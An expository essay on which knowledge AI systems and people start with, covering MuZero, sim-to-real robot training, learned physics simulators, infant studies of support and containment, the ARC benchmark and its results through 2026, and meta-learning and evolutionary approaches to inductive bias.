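By the domain test, the rules of chess are domain-specific, since knowing how a knight moves is useless in Go. Tree search works in chess, Go and Ms. Pac-Man, so it is domain-general, and an empiricist can accept a starting state that includes it. On this measure, MuZero is more empiricist than AlphaZero, although both have plenty built in.

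Marcus suggests that the need for tree search supports the nativist view that children need innate machinery for trees in order to learn language. This inference seems weak, because a tree of possible moves and a tree of phrases have a similar shape, but a learner uses them for very different purposes.

Marcus makes a stronger point when he warns that a small set of built-in methods may suffice for one class of problems and not for others. Even a general method depends on assumptions. AlphaZero's search relies on both players being able to see the whole position, which they can't in poker. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero doesn't directly address such games, and Marcus notes that DeepStack, a successful poker program, had different structures built in.

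The programs also depended on experience that was unusually easy to generate. MuZero didn't have the rules inside its search, but it learned from millions of games in which a computer applied those rules perfectly and almost instantly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind never moved from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Nobody can write down the rules for a robot picking up a cup as exactly as the rules of chess.

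## Contact and support: robots trained in simulation

A robot that puts a cup of coffee on a shelf has to deal with three relations. Its fingers touch the cup, the shelf has to support it, and the cup contains the coffee. The robot's designer can supply the physics of these relations in several ways:

- Write the laws into a simulator and let the robot practise there. This takes little time or money, and falls do no damage. But Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, explain that most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify contact, for instance to a few points. Real materials deform, and real surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping.
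- Learn the laws from recordings. This could cover soft or unfamiliar materials that nobody has good equations for, but recordings are expensive. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning*, mention a collection of about 130,000 robot demonstrations that took 13 robots 17 months.
- Let the robot find out by acting. The physics is then exactly right, but learning a complex skill typically takes weeks or months, and a robot that is still learning can make sudden, violent movements.

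A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the robot's next movement from its sensor readings. Training in a simulator can also produce a policy that does well only because it exploits the simulator's errors, and such a policy may be useless or dangerous on a real robot.

Designers often combine these sources. He and Xu describe a grasping robot that trained in simulation and then on 5,000 real grasps. It succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as a system trained on 580,000 real attempts.

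### A simulator with learned motors

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, combined written and learned physics in one simulator. Their robot, ANYmal, has four legs, weighs about 32 kilograms and is the size of a medium dog. Its legs are stiff links joined by good bearings, so they behave almost exactly like the rigid bodies of textbook mechanics. For the legs and their contact with the ground, the researchers therefore wrote the laws in. One of these is Coulomb's law of friction, which limits how hard a foot can push sideways before it slips:

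sideways force ≤ *μ* × downward force

If *μ* is 0.5, a foot that presses down with 80 newtons can push sideways with up to 40.

The 12 motors were much harder to describe. Each command passes, with delays, through several layers of software, an electric motor, gears and a spring. An earlier written model of such motors had nearly a hundred parameters, and Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a written model without much success. So they trained a small network to predict a motor's turning force from the joint's speed and position error at that moment and two moments just before. The 12 motors produced over a million examples in less than four minutes. The network's average error on held-back data was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model in which motors respond instantly.

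The researchers thus wrote down the laws that were well known and quick to compute, and used measurements for the rest. The policy then learned by trial and error in the simulator, which got through nine days of simulated walking in four hours on a desktop computer. On the real robot, the learned policies outperformed the best earlier controller:

| | Learned policies | Best earlier controller |
|---|---|---|
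| Average error in speed | 0.14 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Mechanical power used | 78 W | 97 W |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |

Another policy learned to get up after a fall. It succeeded from all nine starting positions, including one with the robot almost upside down, but only after the researchers relaxed a limit on joint speed.

The learned motor model was essential. When Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies with the instant motors or with their own written model, the real robot fell before completing a step. They didn't test learning the laws of contact from data, so the experiment doesn't show that those laws had to be written by hand.

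The laws of physics were built into the simulator, not into the policy's starting state, so the policy had to learn how to use contact. It discovered trotting without anyone specifying a gait. This robot had no force sensors in its feet, and training worked only when the policy received a short history of the joints' movements, probably because it could use this history to tell when a foot was touching the ground. The designers also wrote the score that the policy learned to improve. Writing it took about two days for walking and a week for getting up.

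### Varying what the designer doesn't know

Even a well-written law contains numbers that the designer may get wrong. If a simulated floor always has a *μ* of 0.5, a policy could learn to push sideways with 45% of the downward force, and it would then slip on a real floor where *μ* is 0.3. To reduce this risk, domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from one practice run to the next. If *μ* varies between 0.3 and 0.8, the policy can learn to keep its sideways push below 30%, which is safe on all of these floors. But it will then walk too cautiously on a floor where it could push with 80%.

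Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies on 30 simulated versions of the robot ANYmal, varying the mass of its parts by up to 15% and slightly shifting its joints and centres of mass. The policies kept working on the real robot for more than three months, even after it received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff and other changes that added about 2 kilograms.

The method became popular through work on vision. According to He and Xu, in 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on artificial pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) extended the idea from pictures to physical properties and found that policies with a memory handled the variation better. Presumably such a policy can infer from the robot's last few movements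 how slippery or heavy things are, so the robot needn't move equally cautiously everywhere.

The designer still has to choose the ranges. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), policies usually do worse when trained with fixed ranges than when researchers adjust the ranges during the process, although fixed ranges have been enough in several cases.

Randomising a simulator's parameters can't correct a physical law that has the wrong form. If the simulator treats the floor as rigid, for example, no value of the friction coefficient *μ* will make it behave like mud. When Tan and colleagues tried to transfer walking from simulation to a four-legged robot in 2018, varying the physical parameters wasn't enough, and they had to improve the motor model before the transfer worked. Touch may be even harder to simulate, because it depends on tiny surface details that are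 missing from robot models.

### Building in the pairs and learning the law

A designer who doesn't trust any written law can build in something weaker, namely that nearby things affect each other. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, did this for water, sand and a sticky substance they called goop. They represented each material as thousands of particles. At every step, a fixed procedure links all the particles that are within a certain distance of each other, and a network computes a "message" for each link. In a simplified version with one dimension and one round of messages, the step from one moment to the next is:

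- Message from particle *j* to particle *i*: *m*ᵢⱼ = φ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)
- Acceleration of *i*: *a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ
- New velocity: *v*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ
- New position: *x*ᵢ + the new velocity

Here *x* is position, *v* is velocity and φ is the function that the network learns. Suppose particle B is at position 1 and moving right at 0.5. Its neighbours are A, at 0, and C, at 1.8. Particle D, at 5, is too far away to be linked to B. If the learned φ makes particles push each other apart, more strongly at close range, A's message might be +0.1 and C's −0.3. B's acceleration is then their sum, −0.2, so its velocity falls to 0.3 and it moves to 1.3. The real model uses lists of 128 numbers, several rounds of messages, and each particle's recent velocities and material.

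The designers supplied the particles, the links, the use of one φ for every pair and the arithmetic of the last two lines. Because φ receives only the distance and direction between particles, the result doesn't depend on where the scene is. The network had to learn whether particles attract, repel or slide past each other. The cut-off distance is a loose version of what Spelke calls contact, since remote particles can't affect each other directly. But researchers have used similar networks for groups of interacting agents and for the steps of computer algorithms, so most of this structure is general by the domain test.

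The same design learned all three materials, whereas hand-written simulators usually need a separate model for each. It also worked on scenes with at least ten times as many particles as in training. However, it feeds each prediction into the next, so errors build up. In one set of water scenes, the typical position error was about a thousand times larger over 800 steps than over one, although some of that is unavoidable because water is chaotic. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reduced the problem by adding small random errors to the training data, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions.

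The training data came from simulators that people wrote, so the network's sand can be no more realistic than the simulators' sand. The experiment shows that a network can recover a law from particle data, but it doesn't show that anyone can collect such data from real sand. Robots are easier to measure than sand. *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) represents a simulated body as a graph, with the body's parts as nodes and its joints as links, and uses the learned model to help plan the body's movements.

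### A physics engine in the head

People may do something similar when they see that a pile of dishes is about to topple. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), proposed that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine", which works like the programs that move objects in video games. Their model steps a scene forward in short intervals, as a graph network does, but it has the laws of mechanics written in and allows for uncertainty by running the same scene many times with small random changes.

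By exact physics, a block on the edge of a table stays put if its centre is 1 centimetre inside the edge. But if an observer's estimate of its position is typically off by 2 centimetres, the centre will be past the edge in about 31% of simulated runs, so the block looks risky. With the centre 4 centimetres inside, the figure is 2%. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the variation is introduced when the observer makes a judgement, not during training.

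The researchers showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked how likely each was to fall. The model's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions from exact physics correlated at only 0.64. People were right about 66% of the time. Both they and the model rated one delicately balanced but stable tower as almost certain to fall. The researchers chose the amount of randomness that best fitted people's answers, which gave the model a slight advantage, but nearby values also worked well.

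People didn't improve with practice during the experiment, so they must have already had the ability, but they were adults and could have learned it earlier rather than being born with it. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes a continuing debate over whether people use mental simulation or quick rules of thumb that are good enough for the task. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* presents evidence that the mind has a resource specifically for physics, but allows that it might work by general rules instead of simulation. Such a resource would be domain-specific in adults, though experience could have made it so.

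### Support and containment in infants

Infants' ideas about support change a great deal in their first year. Baillargeon's *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy* (2002) summarises experiments in which infants saw a hand release a box in various positions next to a platform. When infants looked longer at an event, this suggested that they had not expected it.

| Age | When infants expect the box to stay up |
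|---|---|
| 3 months | when it touches the platform anywhere, even at the side |
| 4½ to 5½ months | when it rests on top of the platform |
| 6½ months | when a large part of its base rests on the platform |
| 12½ months | when more of the whole box is on the platform than off it, even if the box is lopsided |

This looks like learning, because an infant who had the full law of balance would not start by expecting a box to stay up against the side of a platform. Containment is more complicated. Baillargeon reports in *Infants' Physical World* (2004) that infants of two and a half months already look longer when an object put into a container turns up outside it, as though it had passed through the wall. Yet until about seven and a half months, they aren't surprised when a tall object disappears completely inside a short container. They do notice at four and a half months when the same object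 disappears *behind* the container. If a short cover is lowered over the object and hides it completely, they don't notice anything wrong until about 12 months.

Baillargeon proposes that infants apply general principles, such as solidity, only to the information they have recorded about an event. At first they record that an object went into a container, but not how tall the object was. They then learn that height matters, separately for containers, covers and screens. Baillargeon thinks the general principles are probably innate. On this account, an infant is like a simulator programmed with the right laws but missing many of its settings.

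An attempt to teach infants supports this. After three pairs of demonstrations with tall and short covers, infants aged nine and a half months noticed a violation with new objects, even a day later. But infants learned nothing when the covers had false bottoms that made them all equally shallow. The outcomes were the same as before, so a learner that only recorded which covers hid the object should have done just as well. The infants seem to have needed an outcome that made sense to them. Still, as with object permanence, infants may have learned the principles before anyone tested them.

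Language is one source of experience that researchers can partly rule out. Korean has different verbs for putting things together tightly and loosely, a distinction that cuts across English "in" and "on". English speakers say "in" whether the fit is tight or loose. *Conceptual precursors to language* (Hespos and Spelke, 2004) found that five-month-olds growing up around English distinguished tight from loose fit, like Korean-speaking adults but unlike English-speaking adults. So infants don't get this relation from the words for it. Hespos and Spelke conclude that children attach words to categories they already have, and that English speakers lose sensitivity to this one because their language doesn't mark it. The infants could still have learned the category by watching or handling objects.

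Animals can be tested with less experience. Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023), in *A spontaneous gravity prior*, hatched chicks in the dark and found that the chicks preferred to approach things moving upwards. Since only animals regularly move up against gravity, this preference would help a chick find its mother, but it needn't involve any expectation that unsupported things fall. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* comes closer to testing that expectation. Six-month-old jays with no experience of string holding things up looked longer at pictures in which a piece of cheese lacked enough support, though they had already had six months to see other things fall.

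### World models learned from video

Many robot researchers now train world models that predict video without needing written laws or particles. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) defines the kind most used in robotics as a model that predicts the next frames from the current picture, a series of planned actions and usually an instruction. Robots can use such a model to try out movements before making them, and researchers can use it to produce extra training data. In principle, it can predict the behavior of cloth, dough or anything else that appears in enough videos.

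*DreamDojo* (2026) describes a model trained largely on videos of people, but its designers still build some things in, mostly about actions. The videos don't come with robot commands, so a separate network compresses the changes between two frames into a short list of numbers that stands in for the action. Not every change is caused by the person, so this method has some of the weaknesses of observing without intervening. For robots, the designers describe each movement relative to the robot's position a moment earlier, and match small chunks of actions to the frames they belong to instead of giving every frame the whole plan. This supplies part of the relation between an action and its effect, but nothing about friction or solidity.

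These models can learn physical laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (2026) studied objects whose supports shake, as a shelf does in an earthquake. The shaking reaches the object only through its support, and the training score included no physical law. The model still learned a part of the law of motion that accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in its training data. But it failed to make an object swing when given a single starting frame, so a model can reproduce a law and still be unable to work out the situation the law applies to.

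Video models also fail in cruder ways. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports that they often produce frames that contradict each other or physical reality. This matters if a robot learns from the generated video as if it were a demonstration. A hand-written simulator also makes mistakes, but it applies the same simplified laws every time, so an engineer can look for the wrong one. He and Xu list the physical validation of world models as an open problem in robot learning.

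Some newer systems predict the video and the robot's actions together. According to *PhysTrace* (2026), DreamZero does this with a network first trained to generate video, while Cosmos Policy also predicts how good the resulting situation will be and uses this to plan. It is unclear how much the predictions contribute. *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026) cites Fast-WAM, which stayed competitive without generating video while acting. Learning to predict may have given it useful internal features, much as a chess network can store what a search found. The same paper warns that such a policy might only be repeating behaviour it associates with the current picture, and that accurate-looking video doesn't guarantee causal understanding.

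Several groups have returned to mixing written and learned parts. *Robotic Video World Models* describes some methods in which a written simulator computes an object's rough path from the forces on it, and a video model can then improve the picture. This reduces violations of physics but doesn't eliminate them. SplatSim, which He and Xu describe, keeps a simulator's written physics and replaces only its artificial images with reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained in it succeeded on real robots 86% of the time, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Hwangbo and colleagues had used data to model the motors, and SplatSim's designers used it to model what the camera sees, but both groups relied on written laws for contact.

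## Choosing a starting set: written lists and simulated evolution

Designers of robots and game programs choose what to build in for one kind of task. A few researchers have asked what a machine should start with to learn as widely as a child does. Some have written a list, while others would have a computer search for the starting state, much as evolution produced ours.

### McCarthy's robot child

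The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote an early list of this kind. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) argued that children start life with more than a grammar, because the world has a structure and evolution has given brains ways of recognising it. He added that the main features of the world are billions of years old, so no animal should have to learn them afresh (quoted in *McCarthy*, Sparks, 2001). People had been trying since the 1950s to build an artificial baby that learns from experience. McCarthy thought they had failed because their babies started with only sensations.

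McCarthy (2007), in slides also titled *The Well-Designed Child*, listed what a robot child should have, including:

- Three-dimensional objects, and the difference between appearance and reality. Our senses react only to surfaces, but an object is more stable than any view of it.
- Continuous motion, and the parts of objects.
- Actions and their effects, with a way of working backwards from a goal: to do A, I first need to do B.
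- Natural kinds, such as lemons. Lemons share properties that nobody has discovered yet, so no checklist of visible features defines them, and the child should always expect to learn more.
- Focused curiosity. In the mathematical sense, the saw marks on a wooden wall contain as much information as the news of what is for lunch. A learner that simply collects information has no reason to prefer the lunch.
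- Introspection, which children begin by the age of three.

Most of these reasons are about good design. For objects and collisions, McCarthy also relied on an experiment that Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-olds. Some babies repeatedly watched one object go behind a screen and another come out on the far side, timed as if the first had hit the second. A control group did not see this. The experimenters then removed the screen and showed both groups two events. In one, the first object hit the second. In the other, the first stopped short but the second moved off anyway. The control babies looked at both events equally long, while the others looked longer at the one without contact, so they seem to have inferred a hidden collision earlier. McCarthy took the expectation to be innate, though two-month-olds have had some time to learn.

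He then set the challenge of building a robot baby that passes this test. The robot may start with knowledge of collisions and of hidden objects, but not with knowledge that combines the two. The rule is sensible because a designer who wrote in the combination would only be testing their own program.

McCarthy also bet that a blank slate would take a long time to infer that there are three-dimensional objects. Video models have since learned a good deal about objects without anyone writing that knowledge in. But he was probably right about the time, since the small V-JEPA model described earlier processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

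### Marcus's ten items and Chollet's four

For his 2017 debate with LeCun, Marcus combined two lists into a starting set of ten items. His book *The Algebraic Mind* supplied tools for handling information, such as structured representations, operations over variables, and the distinction between a type and a token (dogs in general and this dog). Spelke's work on infants supplied concepts such as objects, places, paths and obstacles. The set also includes cause, closeness in space and time, what one can do with an object, recognising a pattern in any position, and weighing costs and benefits. Marcus later wrote that he should have included time, and perhaps other people's intentions.

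In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a list for a different purpose: to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Comparing a person with a machine is fair only if both start with similar knowledge, so he designed puzzles that assume as little as possible. They rely on four groups of "priors" taken from research on core knowledge: objects, goals, number, and basic geometry. His list therefore describes what a test-taker needs to know, not how a machine should acquire that knowledge.

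| Item | McCarthy | Marcus | Chollet | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting objects | yes | yes | yes | how long infants look at hidden objects |
| Cause | actions and effects | yes | contact between objects | infants' reactions to collisions |
| Goals | working backwards from them | no | yes | infants' expectations about people's actions |
| Number | no | sets | yes | infants' rough sense of quantity |
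| Space | parts, continuous motion | places, paths, any position | lines, symmetry, inside and outside | studies of infants and animals; success of convolution |
| Kinds and individuals | natural kinds | type and token | no | arguments about concepts and simple networks |
| Rules with variables | a language of thought | yes | no | how people extend patterns to new cases |
| Curiosity, introspection | yes | no | no | mainly arguments about design |

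The evidence is strongest for objects and contact. It is weaker for rules with variables, partly because large studies have failed to reproduce Marcus's own experiment with infants and syllables. All three authors drew on Spelke, so their agreement about objects does not count as three independent findings.

When pressed by the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, LeCun replied that none of the ten needs to be innate in a machine, and he suggested no alternatives. Building some of them in could still be useful. Marcus points out that a robot could learn to walk from experience but might still be better off leaving the factory able to walk, just as a young ibex on a cliff can't survive many mistakes.

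Longer lists also have a drawback. In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke counts six core systems and doubts that there are many more, because an infant with more systems would need more information to decide which one to use. Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker part of his argument, because nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problems.

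### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, come closest to such a test. Each one gives a few examples of an input grid and its output grid, then a new input. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the new output exactly. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

```
             Example 1    Example 2    Test

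Input        R R . .      G . . .      Y . Y .
             R . . B      . . P P      . . . .
             . . . B      . . P P      Y . B B

Output       R R . .      . . . .      ?
             R . . .      . . P P
             . . . .      . . P P
```

The rule "keep the largest object" fits both examples. In the test grid, the largest object is the pair of blue squares (B), since the three yellow ones (Y) don't touch each other. The rule "keep the most common colour" also fits both examples, but it would leave the yellow squares instead. A solver that groups touching squares into objects will probably choose the blue pair. Since both rules fit the examples, the solver needs an inductive bias to choose between them, which Chollet's priors are meant to supply.

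A programmer can build in this bias by writing operations such as "split the grid into connected shapes", "pick the largest" and "erase everything else". The program then tries chains of operations and keeps any that reproduce all the examples. With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three steps and 100 million chains of four, so the search soon becomes slow. Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public contest, in 2020, with 142 hand-written operations and solved about 21% of the hidden puzzles. Together, the entries solved about half the puzzles, so hand-written operations could solve more than any single program did.

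### Solvers that learned

By 2024 the leading contest entries were neural networks that used test-time training. In this method, a network first trains on many puzzles, then trains a little more on the examples from the puzzle it has to solve. Designers usually add rotated and recoloured copies of those examples to supply the knowledge that a rule doesn't depend on direction or particular colours.

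According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the 2025 winner, NVARC, built on a 2024 entry and relied heavily on artificially generated data. The runner-up used a language model adapted to two-dimensional grids. These designers still supplied knowledge, but through the data and the architecture rather than by writing in operations like "pick the largest".

The contest also gave awards for papers. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, reports that the winners needed less help of some kinds. SOAR, a language model trained on its own attempts to write programs, solved up to 52% of the original puzzles without hand-written operations. CompressARC, which trains a network from scratch on each puzzle, solved 20–34%, at least about as many as the hand-written winner of 2020. But CompressARC isn't a blank slate either, because its designers made the network equivariant to changes such as swapping two colours.

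The table gives the best results by year. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. Contest entries run offline with limited computing power, while companies' models can use much more, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Year | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21% (contest) | – | – |
| 2024 | 54% (contest), 88% (OpenAI's o3) | – | – |
| 2025 | about 90% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 24% (contest), 54% (Poetiq) | – |
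| 2026 | 98.5% (several models) | 91% (contest), 96% (GPT-6.2) | 73% (contest), 100% (GPT-6.2) |

ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Poetiq's system repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at a cost of $30 a puzzle. The companies' scores for 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the contest results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

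ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. The player has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. According to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% that spring, on a scale where human performance is 100%. By November, several models scored above 97%.

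Part of the improvement came from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only notes it selected, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Because fuller memory improved the score so much, the earlier failures evidently weren't due to the model lacking a concept of objects or goals.

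### What the scores mean for the priors

The results show that a designer does not have to write Chollet's priors into a solver as explicit operations. Learned solvers overtook hand-written ones on puzzles chosen to make memorised answers useless.

They don't show that a learner can get the priors from nothing. Language models train on enormous amounts of text in which people describe objects, count things and explain their goals. Some have probably trained on ARC as well. The puzzle files store colours as digits, and *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models used the correct colours without anyone mentioning them. Artificially generated puzzles also reflect their makers' ideas about which rules are natural.

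We also can't tell from a correct answer which concepts the solver used. In both examples above, the most common colour belongs to the largest object, so a solver with no notion of an object could often get such puzzles right by finding the most common colour. And since Chollet assumed the four priors when he designed ARC, we can't use ARC scores to determine whether they are innate in people. We can learn more about machines from SOAR and CompressARC than from the highest scores, because their designers stated more exactly what the systems started with.

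### Meta-learning, step by step

A designer who doesn't know what belongs on the list can use a procedure to find the starting state. One such procedure is meta-learning, which was used to teach convolutional networks the same-different relation. The network learns each task in an inner loop, and an outer loop adjusts its initial weights.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w*. Each task has a target number, and the error is the squared distance between *w* and the target. The inner loop runs only one training step, which moves *w* halfway to the target.

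1. Start at *w* = 0, and make a copy for each of two tasks, with targets 8 and 12.
2. Train each copy for one step. They move to 4 and 6.
3. Measure what error remains: (4 − 8)² + (6 − 12)² = 16 + 36 = 52.
4. Work out how this total would change if the starting weight were slightly different. A higher start would reduce it, so raise the start a little, say to 1.
5. Discard the trained copies and repeat from the new start.

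The start approaches 10. From there, one training step takes the copies to 9 and 11, and the total error is 2. A new task with target 11 also becomes easier, with an error of 0.25 after one step, compared with 30.25 from the original start. But a task with target −30 becomes harder, with an error of 400 instead of 225. The outer loop has produced a bias that suits tasks like the ones it trained on.

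A real network has far more weights, so the outer loop can find starting weights that aren't good at any of the tasks but improve a lot with a little training. The designer still chooses the training tasks, though, and they largely determine the bias.

### Giving a network a Bayesian learner's bias

R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used this method for language in a 2025 study. They wanted to combine the flexibility of a network with the efficiency of a Bayesian learner by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, which can learn a formal language from a few examples. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a precise rule. In the language AⁿBⁿ, each string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, as in AB, AABB and AAABBB. The Bayesian learner's prior, the probability it gives each possible rule before seeing any data, is higher for rules with shorter definitions.

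Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, describe and criticise McCoy and Griffiths's procedure. In each of 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths drew a language at random from a Bayesian prior, trained a copy of the network on it, and adjusted the original network's weights according to the copy's errors on new strings. They then tested the network on 56 formal languages. It did about as well as the Bayesian learner and much better than ordinary networks.

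Well and colleagues object that this doesn't give the network a prior. In Bayesian learning, a prior covers many hypotheses and penalises complicated ones throughout learning. Initial weights are only one hypothesis, and later training doesn't penalise the network for moving away from them. McCoy and Griffiths stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues let it run for about 55, the network overfitted. Its error on the training strings kept falling while its error on new ones rose.

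They also criticise McCoy and Griffiths for scoring the network on only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, which for AⁿBⁿ are the 25 shortest. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network got a perfect score. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 As, and stopped too early on every longer one. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct up to 45 As. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the actual rule, which works for any length.

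In the data that both groups used, only about one string in five million would have more than 38 As, so the failure makes almost no practical difference. But it shows that the network hadn't learned to match the two numbers in general, even though networks of this type can represent a counter.

One of Well and colleagues' results is more favourable to McCoy and Griffiths. After training on ten strings, none with more than four As, the network got the endings right for strings with up to 51. It can't have learned this from ten strings alone, so the outer loop had presumably given it something like a counter with a limited range. That is an inductive bias in the sense used here, even if it isn't a Bayesian prior. Well and colleagues also consider a related defence, that starting training from a good place and stopping early amounts to having a prior. They answer that the proof of this covers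 only much simpler models, and that nothing in the method determines when to stop.

### Letting selection decide

McCoy and Griffiths chose the bias they wanted and then trained it into a network. Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*..., proposes leaving that choice to simulated evolution. Grimmer argues that the usual way of training networks, from random weights with a general learning rule, assumes an empiricist starting state and so can't be evidence for one. In the proposed simulations, each inner loop represents a lifetime, and the outer loop runs across generations. Genes set both the initial weights and the learning rule, and selection determines how much knowledge goes into each.

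The paper contains two derivations. One concerns a population whose genes vary slightly around an average. From mutation and selection, Grimmer derives roughly this rule for each generation:

new average = old average + variance × slope of log fitness + noise

If the variance is 0.04 and the slope is 5, the average moves by 0.2, plus or minus noise. This has the same form as training a network, which also moves numbers a small step in the direction of improvement. The population's variance acts as the step size, so a more varied population evolves faster.

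The other derivation concerns what counts as improvement. Grimmer imagines young birds that have to identify a series of predators, with a fixed chance of dying each time they fail. If this chance is 10%, a bird that fails twice before learning the task has a 0.9² = 81% chance of surviving, while one that fails ten times has a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance, even if both end up equally skilled. Selection therefore favours fast learning. Taking logarithms turns this product of survival chances into a sum over the whole of childhood, which is exactly what an existing meta-learning method, MAML++, maximises.

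Grimmer then separates the effect of a genetic change into a part that works through the initial weights and a part that works through the learning rule. Birds might evolve an innate ability to detect edges, because every generation needs it, but learn which predators live nearby, because that changes. Evolution might also protect innate knowledge by making some connections hard to alter, or it might improve the learning rule for all tasks.

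These examples are speculation, as Grimmer says, and the paper reports no simulations. The derivations also assume that the animals reproduce asexually, that their genes vary continuously, that mutations are equally likely in every direction, and that the structure of the brain stays fixed. Real genes violate most of these assumptions. The mathematics shows that meta-learning can represent one simple kind of evolution, but not that human minds evolved this way or which knowledge would become innate.

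Grimmer's estimate of evolution's data is also less persuasive than it looks. At 20,000 words a day, a line of parents and children would have heard 730 billion words in 100,000 years, somewhat more than GPT-3 was trained on. But GPT-3's weights changed in response to the words themselves, while genes changed only according to who survived and had children. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years allows about 4,000 rounds of selection, which provide far less information about any particular word or rule.

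Earlier experiments have tested parts of the general idea. In *The Evolution of Learning*, David Chalmers evolved learning rules for very small networks. He found that selection could produce a standard rule that changes each weight in proportion to the error, and that varied tasks favoured more general rules. More recently, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) combined simulated selection with learning during a network's lifetime. The evolved networks learned faster and in a different way.

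Chalmers's result may be a problem for Grimmer's claim that such simulations would be neutral. If varied tasks favour general learning and constant ones favour innate knowledge, a researcher can influence the outcome by choosing the environment. Deciding between nativism and empiricism would then require evidence about our ancestors' environment, which is hard to get. Still, the question of what that environment was like is more definite than the one nativists and empiricists usually argue about.

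Grimmer's proposal also changes the practical advice people draw from Sutton's "bitter lesson". If the lesson is to replace human design with computation, it counts equally against building in a handwritten grammar and writing the learning rule by hand, but it doesn't count against evolving a grammar.

### Is evolution a kind of learning?

Marcus sees evolution as a way to build machinery that contains prior knowledge, not as an alternative to having prior knowledge. An empiricist might reply that if a procedure so similar to training can produce innate structure, evolution is just learning on a longer timescale, and all knowledge comes from experience, some of it our ancestors'. Marcus calls this one of the weakest replies he has heard. He argues that it stretches "learning" to cover everything Locke, Plato and Chomsky had in mind, and that if any change over time counts, the formation of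 rocks is learning too.

The comparison with rocks is unfair to the empiricist, because selection, unlike erosion, keeps what works, and Grimmer's derivation makes its resemblance to training precise. But Marcus is right that the relabelling doesn't settle the original dispute. If a chick expects hidden objects to persist before it has seen one hidden, it didn't learn this in its own life, however its ancestors acquired the expectation. What the species acquired may therefore differ from what the individual acquired.

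For machines, we also have to say which learner we mean. The text a language model trains on is experience during training, but when the trained model is given an ARC puzzle, it starts with the weights it got from that text. It may then need only two or three examples to find a rule about objects. CompressARC starts each puzzle with untrained weights, so it can't draw on any such text.
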